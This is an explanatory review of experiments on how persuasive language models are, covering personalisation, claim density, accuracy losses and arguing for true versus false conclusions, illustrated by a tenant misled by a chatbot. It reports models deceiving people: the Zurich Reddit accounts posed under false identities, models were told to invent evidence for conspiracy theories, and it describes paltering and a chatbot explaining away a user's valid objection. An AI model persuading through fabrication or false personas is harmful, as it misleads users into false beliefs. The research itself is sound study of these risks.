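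Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in the laboratory, but ranks current systems between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion. These views are compatible because Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, reaching mass audiences and deceiving people. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also favours AI. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so the result reflects deception as well as skill at arguing. It also comes from a forum where people who post have already offered their attention.

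### From beating a debater to arguing with a user

In the contests that produced these figures, each participant talked with either a debater or the AI, and the researchers compared how far opinions moved in the two groups. The debaters never argued against the AI, so we can't tell from these results who would win a debate in front of an audience that heard both sides. We also can't tell whether skilled debaters are hard to persuade, because the researchers didn't measure the debaters' opinions.

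For a user who disagrees with an assistant, the AI's effect compared with the control group is therefore more relevant than its lead over other persuaders, because someone like the tenant with the rent increase isn't choosing between a chatbot and a world champion. Even the 13-point effect is a poor estimate of what would happen to her, since it comes from models instructed to persuade, on questions of policy rather than fact.

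Chatbots' persuasive advantage over people matters if she would otherwise have asked a person. Suppose she would have had a live chat with a housing adviser she had never met. The contests suggest that a chatbot set on defending its answer would shift her view further than the adviser would, but not that it would be right more often. In the policy contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. If the two were wrong equally often, she would be worse off with the one that argued more persuasively for its mistakes, unless it also did more to talk her out of her own mistakes.

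Some of the limits on the contests offer the tenant little protection. She started the conversation and reads the replies, so the chatbot already has the attention that Tadepalli and Simon consider hard to get. The exchange is also in writing, which favors the AI. Knowing more about the subject might help, though in the policy contests it only narrowed the AI's lead from 7.0 points to 5.4. Firm knowledge of a specific fact seems to protect people much better. When Anthropic had a model argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, readers hardly changed their views, but few tenants know an appeal deadline that well.

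## Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

In the contests, the persuaders were talking to strangers. Many chatbots now keep notes on their users, and a campaign could give a chatbot a file on each voter. Personalisation means using such information to tailor a message, and experimental results differ on how much it helps. In one experiment, GPT-4 seemed to become much more persuasive in debates when it had six facts about its opponent. In the largest experiment, personal information increased the persuasive effect by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

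Researchers use "personalization" to mean three different things. The first is demographic targeting, which gives the model a profile of the listener, such as their age and politics, so that it can pick arguments that tend to suit people like them. Some researchers use personality traits instead. The second is answering the reasons a person has just given, as the tenant's chatbot did when it explained away her neighbour's case. The third is memory, which lets a chatbot draw on months of earlier conversations.

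In the persuasion experiments below, researchers told the model which side to take or asked it to write an advert. Only the study of memory looked at ordinary advice, and it didn't measure persuasion on a disputed claim.

### Six facts about a debate opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the debate experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) with 900 Americans. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A website then paired each of them with GPT-4 or another participant, gave the pair a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned their sides. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which allowed four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion.

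In half of the debates, one side could see the six facts about the other. When that side was GPT-4, its prompt included an instruction to "astutely use this information" to choose persuasive arguments. The table compares each set-up with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. The figures are changes in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent.

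| Opponent | Had the six facts? | Change in odds | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 | no | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Another person | yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with the facts was clearly more persuasive than an uninformed person. But the 81% also includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the facts. The difference between the first two rows gives the benefit of the facts alone, which is about 49% higher odds. That estimate comes from 150 people in each group and is barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds. Small experiments with barely significant results also tend to overestimate effects, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

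The result is harder to apply outside this format because participants were told which side to argue. In every set-up except the one where GPT-4 had personal information about them, they tended to finish more convinced of that side. Part of GPT-4's success may therefore have been to stop people from being persuaded by their own arguments, whereas someone asking a chatbot a question has not been told to defend a position.

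Salvi and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4's writing style between debates with and without personal information. They suspect that the information helped it choose which arguments to raise. People who had the same information did no better than people without it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read it and work out how to use it.

### Targeted messages

Microtargeting is the campaign practice of tailoring messages to individuals or small groups. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested it on 8,587 Americans, using single written messages rather than conversation. GPT-4 wrote the messages, each about 200 words long and on one of four issues. Some used between one and nine true details about the reader, such as their religion, occupation or party. Others used false details, and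 a third set was written for a general audience. A control group read nothing.

The general messages moved people by 6.20 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The gap between general and correctly targeted messages could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). On two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the general messages were significantly more persuasive. Messages targeted using nine facts about a person were no more persuasive than those using one.

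Targeting can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages moved most groups in similar ways. They also suggest that GPT-4's messages may have misrepresented what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common opinion and so felt like stereotypes. When critics warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it did not show that AI personalisation fails. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and had themselves called for tests of personalisation in conversation.

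The 19-model UK study provided such a test. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information:

- In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the prompt.
- They also trained some models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating and reasons and details such as age, education and party.
- In the most elaborate, a second model used all of this information to pick the most persuasive of 12 or 20 draft replies.

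Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalisation works, but that its contribution is small. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than a point. Adding the rating and reasons to the prompt made no detectable difference in the first set of conversations and added 0.62 points in the second.

The University of Zurich's undisclosed Reddit experiment also tested personalised arguments. A separate model guessed each user's age, gender, politics and other details from their earlier posts, and passed those guesses to the persuading model. According to a draft of the results, personalised arguments did barely better than those written without the guesses. After the forum's moderators protested, the researchers agreed not to publish, so other scientists could not check a full account. The accounts'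 false identities also make the result harder to interpret, and the experiment measured success by whether users publicly credited a comment with changing their view, not by ratings before and after. The draft is therefore weak evidence, but it does not support a large gain from targeting.

### Adverts matched to personality

Studies of personality give more support to targeting. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for "someone who is reserved and quiet". Participants saw both and marked on a scale which they found more effective. In an experiment with 471 people, a participant one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned about 0.3 standard deviations further toward the extravert's advert. Openness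 and conscientiousness also predicted which adverts people preferred, but agreeableness did not. Telling participants that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a pop-up warning about the targeting, but the matched adverts kept their advantage.

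Most of this evidence concerns which message people prefer, and people can prefer an advert without changing their minds. A side-by-side comparison also draws attention to the feature that differs. Matz and colleagues used other measures in their later experiments and report effects on attitudes and intended behaviour. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, cites an experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system without making it more persuasive.

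### Why the results disagree

The studies define personalisation differently, but this explains only some of their disagreement. The table lists what each study varied and whether the version without personal information could still respond to what the person said.

| Study | Information tested | Could the other version respond? | Result of personalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | six demographic facts | yes | about 49% higher odds of agreeing more |
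| Hackenburg and Margetts | one to nine demographic and political facts | no | 1.4 points lower, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | stated attitude and reasons, in some versions also demographic facts | yes | 0.43 points higher |
| Matz and colleagues | personality or moral values | no | people mostly preferred matching adverts |
| Simchon and colleagues | personality | no | people rated matching adverts more persuasive |

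The debate and message experiments both tested demographic targeting, so the kind of personalisation can't explain why their results differ. Conversation doesn't explain it either, because some versions in the UK study used demographic facts in conversation and still gained less than a point. The results most likely differ because the debate experiment was small and overestimated the gain.

Its format may also have made targeting unusually useful. The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. Conversations in the UK study were long enough for a model to try several arguments and pursue whichever one the person took seriously, so a profile would save it little time. This fits the suspicion that the personal facts helped GPT-4 choose its arguments, but neither experiment tested this by varying the length of the replies.

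Adapting to a person may still matter despite the small gain in the UK study, because both the personalised and the generic models could respond to the reasons people gave during the conversation. Including those reasons in the prompt only let the personalised model use them from the start. To measure how much responding to them helps, researchers would need a model that talks for just as long but ignores what the person says.

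The closest available comparison is between conversations and fixed texts. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages in the UK study, and more persuasive than lists of the known facts in the experiments on new conspiracy theories. This is probably partly because the model can respond to people's reasons in a conversation, but conversations also contain more text and hold attention for longer.

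*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones that encouraged people to think the issue through were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The UK study found an advantage for conversation, and that finding is more reliable because the study was much larger, but the size of the advantage may depend on how the model uses the conversation.

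### Five days of memory

A chatbot that remembers its user could become more persuasive by learning which arguments work on them, or by earning their trust. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied an early stage of this. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about relationship topics, such as how to set boundaries. One group's chatbot started afresh each day. Another group's received a summary of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand.

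On the last day, participants used suggestions from an AI to come up with new uses for a household object. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on avoiding those. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had none, but they accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones (P = 0.027). Akbulut and colleagues had not planned that comparison and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be a fluke.

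Personalisation did not make people more willing to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to act on it than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 SDs with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the personalisation instructions given to both groups' chatbots may have caused this. Willingness rose over the five days in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness.

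Repeated use therefore seems to have mattered more than memory. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the analysis left out the tenth of participants who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot less. Five days is also a short time to build trust. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a chatbot's access to past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. If people argue less with a friend, memory could matter more after several months, but neither study tested this on a disputed claim.

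### When the model is mistaken

None of these experiments tested how personal information affects an honest error, so we can only infer its effect on the tenant. Her age and party would probably make little difference. The chatbot raised her belief in the false deadline from 35 to 80. An extra 0.43 points, or even a 5% larger shift, would leave her belief at 80 to 82, and she would still miss the real deadline.

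Other personal facts can make a chatbot more accurate, even if they do little to make it more persuasive. The chatbot cited a rule that did not apply to the tenant, and it might have found the right one if it had known where she lived and what kind of tenancy she had.

The chatbot's ability to answer her reasons does more harm. If a leaflet had given her the wrong deadline, she would still have had her neighbour's experience as evidence against it. The chatbot explained away the only evidence she had. Yet her objection was also the best chance of catching the error, because a neighbour who had to hurry is a reason to check the deadline again. A chatbot that only rebuts objections misses that chance.

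The effect of memory is the hardest to predict. If the chatbot had given her good answers for months, she might reasonably have trusted it on this one too. The extra suggestions that people accepted in the memory study were plausible, and so is a two-month deadline. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in fitting sound arguments to a person, but warn that an assistant that learns a user's views may stop showing them anything that contradicts those views. Similarly, if the chatbot saved "appeal due in two months" in its notes on her case, it could repeat the false date every time she asked about the rent.

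## What makes the arguments work?

In the UK study of 19 models, personal information added very little to the persuasive effect, so most of the effect must come from something else. The best-supported explanation is that models quickly supply many relevant factual claims. Almost all the evidence comes from models that were instructed to argue for a position. One debunking experiment came closer to ordinary use by including a version in which the model was told to inform people without trying to persuade them.

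### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in pre-training, which varied more than ten-thousandfold across the models. Each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasive effect. The gain was similar, at 1.8 points, among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the measured gain was only 0.3 points, and the true gain could easily be zero.

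How developers train a model seems to matter more than its size. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both thought to be much larger. It also beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is about the same size, by 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that using a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points.

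The researchers also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The fine-tuning made no detectable difference.

The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method did not train the persuading model, so the whole gain came from choosing among its drafts.

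Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the open models' effect, which was 7.3 points without it. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference.

Each model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Those techniques may still work for human persuaders, since the experiment tested only how well models use them.

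### Counting the claims

To find out what the successful methods had in common, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in more than 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769 claims, and its counts on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. A conversation's claim density is the number of such claims it contains.

The instruction to use facts raised claim density most. It led the March 2025 GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The replies that the reward model selected for the open models also contained more facts, although it had not been instructed to look for them. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions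 tested, and 75% among companies' own models.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the effect of the instructions is an experimental result, but the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation. An instruction to use facts may also make a model write more or sound more serious, and either could change people's minds.

### What the extra claims cost in accuracy

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of every claim, and again compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims counted as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

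| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points higher | 10 to 16 percentage points lower in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Reward model chooses the replies of open models | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 lower |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 lower |
| Open models imitate persuasive conversations | no detectable change | 4.9 higher |
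| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent information | no detectable change | 2.5 lower |

When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A plausible reason is that a model asked for 25 facts runs out of well-established ones and starts to guess, but the study did not test this.

A more persuasive model is not always less accurate. Among the open models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell with particular instructions and training methods, so a developer might be able to avoid the loss.

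The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the extra persuasion, not its cause. Telling Llama to invent information did not make it more persuasive, although this is a weak test because its share of false claims rose only slightly. Across all versions, versions that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

People still hear more falsehoods from a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or about seven false claims per conversation. A typical conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

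### Holding the model to human speed

The latest version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test from the contests with champion debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In one condition, the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a plausible range of 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

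People talked with the restricted AI for as many turns as before, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop. They rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they learned fell by the same amount. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

This experiment shows that speed and length together produced the AI's lead, but it can't separate their effect from that of the number of claims. The restriction cut claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but it also gave people more time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long messages that arrive instantly may give readers less chance to think of objections.

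The evidence on the number of claims is correlational. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%, so they suggested that claims persuade whether or not they are true. That would make sense if listeners can't tell which claims are false. But 13 groups is a small sample, and any mistakes by the automated fact-checker would make the count of accurate claims a worse predictor than it should be.

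Extra claims also seem to add less once there are already many. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the restricted one and moved people 4.2 points further. That is about 0.17 points per extra claim, little more than half the rate in the 19-model study. The coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI with far fewer claims. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five.

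Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might help persuade people, and their data fit all three. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

### Removing the evidence

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) started from a debunking conversation known to work and changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants who believed a conspiracy theory. The table shows how far belief fell during each version.

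| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Lin's team found something similar in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

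Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the experiment supports the claim that the model's evidence and reasoning matter. It doesn't show which part of them matters, since the instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together. It also doesn't rule out smaller contributions from the other features, because it could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect.

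Costello and colleagues also did a correlational analysis of how the model argued in each conversation. Belief fell further when the model relied more on evidence and expert sources, while building rapport and telling stories made no detectable difference.

The version with short replies is evidence against the idea that more claims are always better. It halved the number of words and cut claims from 26 per conversation to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, belief should have fallen by about 2.5 points less than in the standard version. Instead it fell by 2.7 points more, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counter-evidence may matter more than the amount. This is compatible with the debaters' results if a few relevant facts account for most of the persuasion. A model that can produce 37 claims would then be more likely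 to include those facts, but the other claims would add little.

Their second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether persuasion required a conversation. A single message that answered the participant's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (plausible range 58% to 101%). In the 19-model study, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 that did not respond to the reader had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. The studies covered different subjects, but the comparison suggests that much of conversation's advantage comes from learning what a person thinks and giving them relevant facts.

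### Do people argue less with a machine?

A different explanation is that people are less defensive with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model told to argue against their view wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

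Participants said this was because they thought an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. When people argue back, they think of more reasons for their own view and become harder to persuade. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and Jung told participants that it could change its position, and also when they asked participants to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants could not reply to the message.

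Other experiments on conversation have found different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o try to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two groups. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

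*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Tomaino's result. Compared with a control group, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell 7.9 points more when people thought they were discussing them with an AI, and 13.8 points more when they thought they were discussing them with a person, such as a journalist. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, and there was no clear difference in how much they argued back. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the "human" group more trusting than the AI group.

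The studies may disagree because their topics differed. Someone who prefers morning exercise has little evidence to defend, so their willingness to argue may matter a lot, while a conspiracy believer faces specific counter-evidence. The labels also differed. People may be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with an AI. That could explain why Boissin and colleagues found no difference, but not what Ballot and colleagues found.

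Labelling written messages as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive they are, which fits Tomaino's finding that the AI's advantage depends on being able to reply. *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled* (2026) describes an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans, in which the label made policy messages no less persuasive. Information that damages the source's credibility, however, can reduce persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had heard that the model was biased rated it 0.31 SDs less persuasive.

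Information is still needed to explain why the arguments work. In the contests, nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, yet the AI led by about five points. Boissin and colleagues likewise attribute the effect of debunking to the evidence. At most, reluctance to argue with a machine adds to the effect in some conversations, and it probably matters most where there are few facts to discuss.

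There is less evidence that assertive wording makes the arguments persuasive. In the earlier quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, the model's use of absolute words helped explain its lead. In the contests, the AI used fewer absolute and emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less. Controlling for all three kinds of wording did not reduce its lead. These results compare persuaders, so they don't show how confident wording affects someone who receives a wrong answer.

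### How a mistaken model can use the same method

A model can quickly produce many relevant claims even when it is wrong. If the tenant asks why the deadline is two months, the chatbot can explain how rent tribunals work, which form she needs and how officials compare local rents. All of that may be true, but none of it supports the two-month deadline. If she takes the number of claims as a sign that the chatbot knows the subject, the true ones will make the false deadline more believable.

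A chatbot could persuade someone without being instructed to. In the debunking experiment, a model told only to inform people changed their beliefs as much as one told to persuade them. However, the informing model's instructions still singled out a belief, which it argued against with good evidence. An ordinary assistant might give a two-sentence answer with far fewer claims.

How much less persuasive a model is when it argues for something false depends on why its claims persuade people. If the number of claims matters most, the chatbot should lose little, because it can make as many claims for a two-month deadline as for a one-month deadline. If relevant evidence matters most, it should do worse, because there is less good evidence for a false deadline. The contests give some support for the number of claims mattering, and the short debunking replies give some support for relevance, but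 neither compared true conclusions with false ones.

The chatbot's speed also makes checking harder. It can write 300 words in a second, while the tenant may need several minutes to look up a single housing rule. When she doubts the answer and asks for an explanation, she gets more claims to check. She would catch the mistake if one of them gave the real deadline, but the chatbot doesn't have it.

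## Do arguments for false conclusions persuade as well as arguments for true ones?

The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true conclusions are than arguments for false ones. A chatbot that argues for the wrong appeal deadline will convince far fewer tenants than one that argues for the right deadline if the truth advantage is large, and just as many if it is zero.

In experiments that compare them directly, arguments for true and false conclusions change beliefs by nearly the same amount on average. True conclusions have a larger advantage when the outcome is a drastic change of mind or what people are willing to post online. In all of these experiments, researchers told the model which position to argue for, and in most cases they also allowed it to invent evidence.

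### Reasons to expect an advantage, and to doubt it

True conclusions usually have more evidence behind them, and debunking conversations lost most of their effect when researchers removed the evidence. People are also less gullible than many assume. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people respond to strong arguments and resist weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. On this view, a model arguing for something false would be less persuasive, because it has less evidence to offer and people notice when an argument is weak.

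But people rarely stop mid-conversation to look up a document that a chatbot mentions, so an invented document may persuade them as much as a real one. A model that is free to invent evidence can also choose whatever would be most convincing, while an honest debunker is limited to the evidence that exists, so arguments for false conclusions might have the advantage.

Paltering is the selective use of true statements to lead a listener to a false conclusion. For example, a model could list documented government secrets from the 1960s and leave the listener to infer that the government also faked the moon landing. Checking each claim would not expose the false inference.

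### Arguing people into a theory and out of it

Costello and colleagues tested how persuasive language models are when they argue for and against conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those with ratings between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

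They chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. If the model had argued with believers in one group and sceptics in the other, those differences could have been mistaken for an effect of whether the conclusion was true.

In three of the experiments, researchers instructed the model to argue as a confident expert, to persist, and to invent evidence if that helped. The instructions differed only in which side the model was to argue. One participant's belief in the theory that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 after the model cited classified documents and independent laboratory tests.

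In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by just under 14 points when the model argued for it and fell by about 12 when the model argued against it. In the second, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o, and belief rose by about 12 points or fell by about 13. The rise and the fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount in either experiment. The conversations in the first experiment also changed belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, raising it when the model had promoted a theory and lowering it when the model had debunked one.

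These figures are changes from people's earlier ratings, because the experiments had no control group that discussed something neutral. In the original debunking experiments, belief fell slightly even in the control group. A similar fall here would make debunking look a little more effective than it was and promotion a little less effective, so it can't be hiding an advantage for true arguments.

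The fourth experiment tested newer models on 1,272 people. The table gives average changes in belief, with plausible ranges, for the three models that usually followed instructions.

| Model | Rise when told to argue for the theory | Fall when told to argue against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points (19.9 to 26.4) | 17.1 points (12.8 to 21.4) | 41% |
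| Grok 4 | 20.9 points (17.2 to 24.5) | 18.5 points (14.1 to 22.9) | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points (11.1 to 21.2) | 25.3 points (19.4 to 31.1) | 89% |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Averaged over the three models in the table, belief rose by 20.1 points when the models promoted a theory and fell by 20.3 points when they debunked one. Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini was better at debunking them, though some of that difference is probably chance, since each group had only about 160 people. All three models moved people further in both directions than GPT-4o had, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o. More persuasive models seem to have become better at arguing for both sides, with no sign that they improved more at arguing for the true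 one.

However, participants chose which conspiracy theories to discuss, and not all of those theories are known to be false. One was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which has been neither proven nor disproven. Including such theories alongside the moon-landing hoax would make any advantage for true conclusions harder to detect. The first experiment's results for individual topics can't settle whether there is such an advantage. On the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, debunking moved people by 26 points and promotion by 19, as one would expect if truth had an advantage, but only 43 people discussed it. On the Kennedy assassination, which 178 people discussed, both effects were about 14 points.

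### How much lying does it take?

Costello and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of the claims. In the first experiment, about 27% of the checkable claims supporting a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 12% of those opposing one. Even when allowed to lie, the model arguing for conspiracy theories made mostly accurate claims.

Making more false claims did not obviously make the models more persuasive. Among the newer models, Claude's arguments for the theories contained the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini's contained the largest share and raised it the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the UK study, where telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

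Among conversations in which the model promoted a theory, the researchers separately analysed the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments, nearly as much as the average for all such conversations. This looks like paltering, or misleading people with true statements, but accuracy was not randomly assigned. The model may have been more accurate when the theory had more true facts in its favour.

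True conclusions had a small advantage when both sides had to be accurate. In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only truthful arguments. In conversations where it was willing to argue for either side, promotion moved people 3.1 points less than debunking (plausible range 0.1 to 6.1). The first argument for a truth advantage seems partly right that true conclusions have better evidence behind them, but the difference disappears when a model can make up the missing evidence.

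### Drastic changes of mind

In the first experiment, the model changed people's beliefs by similar amounts on average whether it promoted a theory or debunked it. Promotion commonly produced small increases in belief. Very large changes were more common after debunking, when 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, about twice the share after promotion. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment.

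Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs. If so, arguments for true conclusions may have an advantage in the changes that matter most, because someone whose belief rating falls from 55 to 15 has gone from undecided to disbelieving.

The scale explains part of the difference. The average starting rating was 55 out of 100, so people had more room to fall than to rise. The published effect sizes imply that starting ratings had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a third of people started above 60, too high to rise by 40 points, but only a tenth started below 40, too low to fall by that much. That would make very large falls about 1.4 times as common as very large rises, which leaves some of the twofold difference unexplained. The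 researchers also had not predicted this pattern before looking at the results.

### What people would post

Arguments for true conclusions had their clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote one mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and one after, and rated how likely they were to share each. Five AI models scored whether the posts supported or opposed the theory.

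After debunking, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Promotion raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by only 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post, although the two had changed private beliefs by nearly the same amount.

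Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than what they believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. This would explain why the difference also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side. They argue that participants' wish to please the researchers can't explain the difference, since that pressure should have been equal in both groups.

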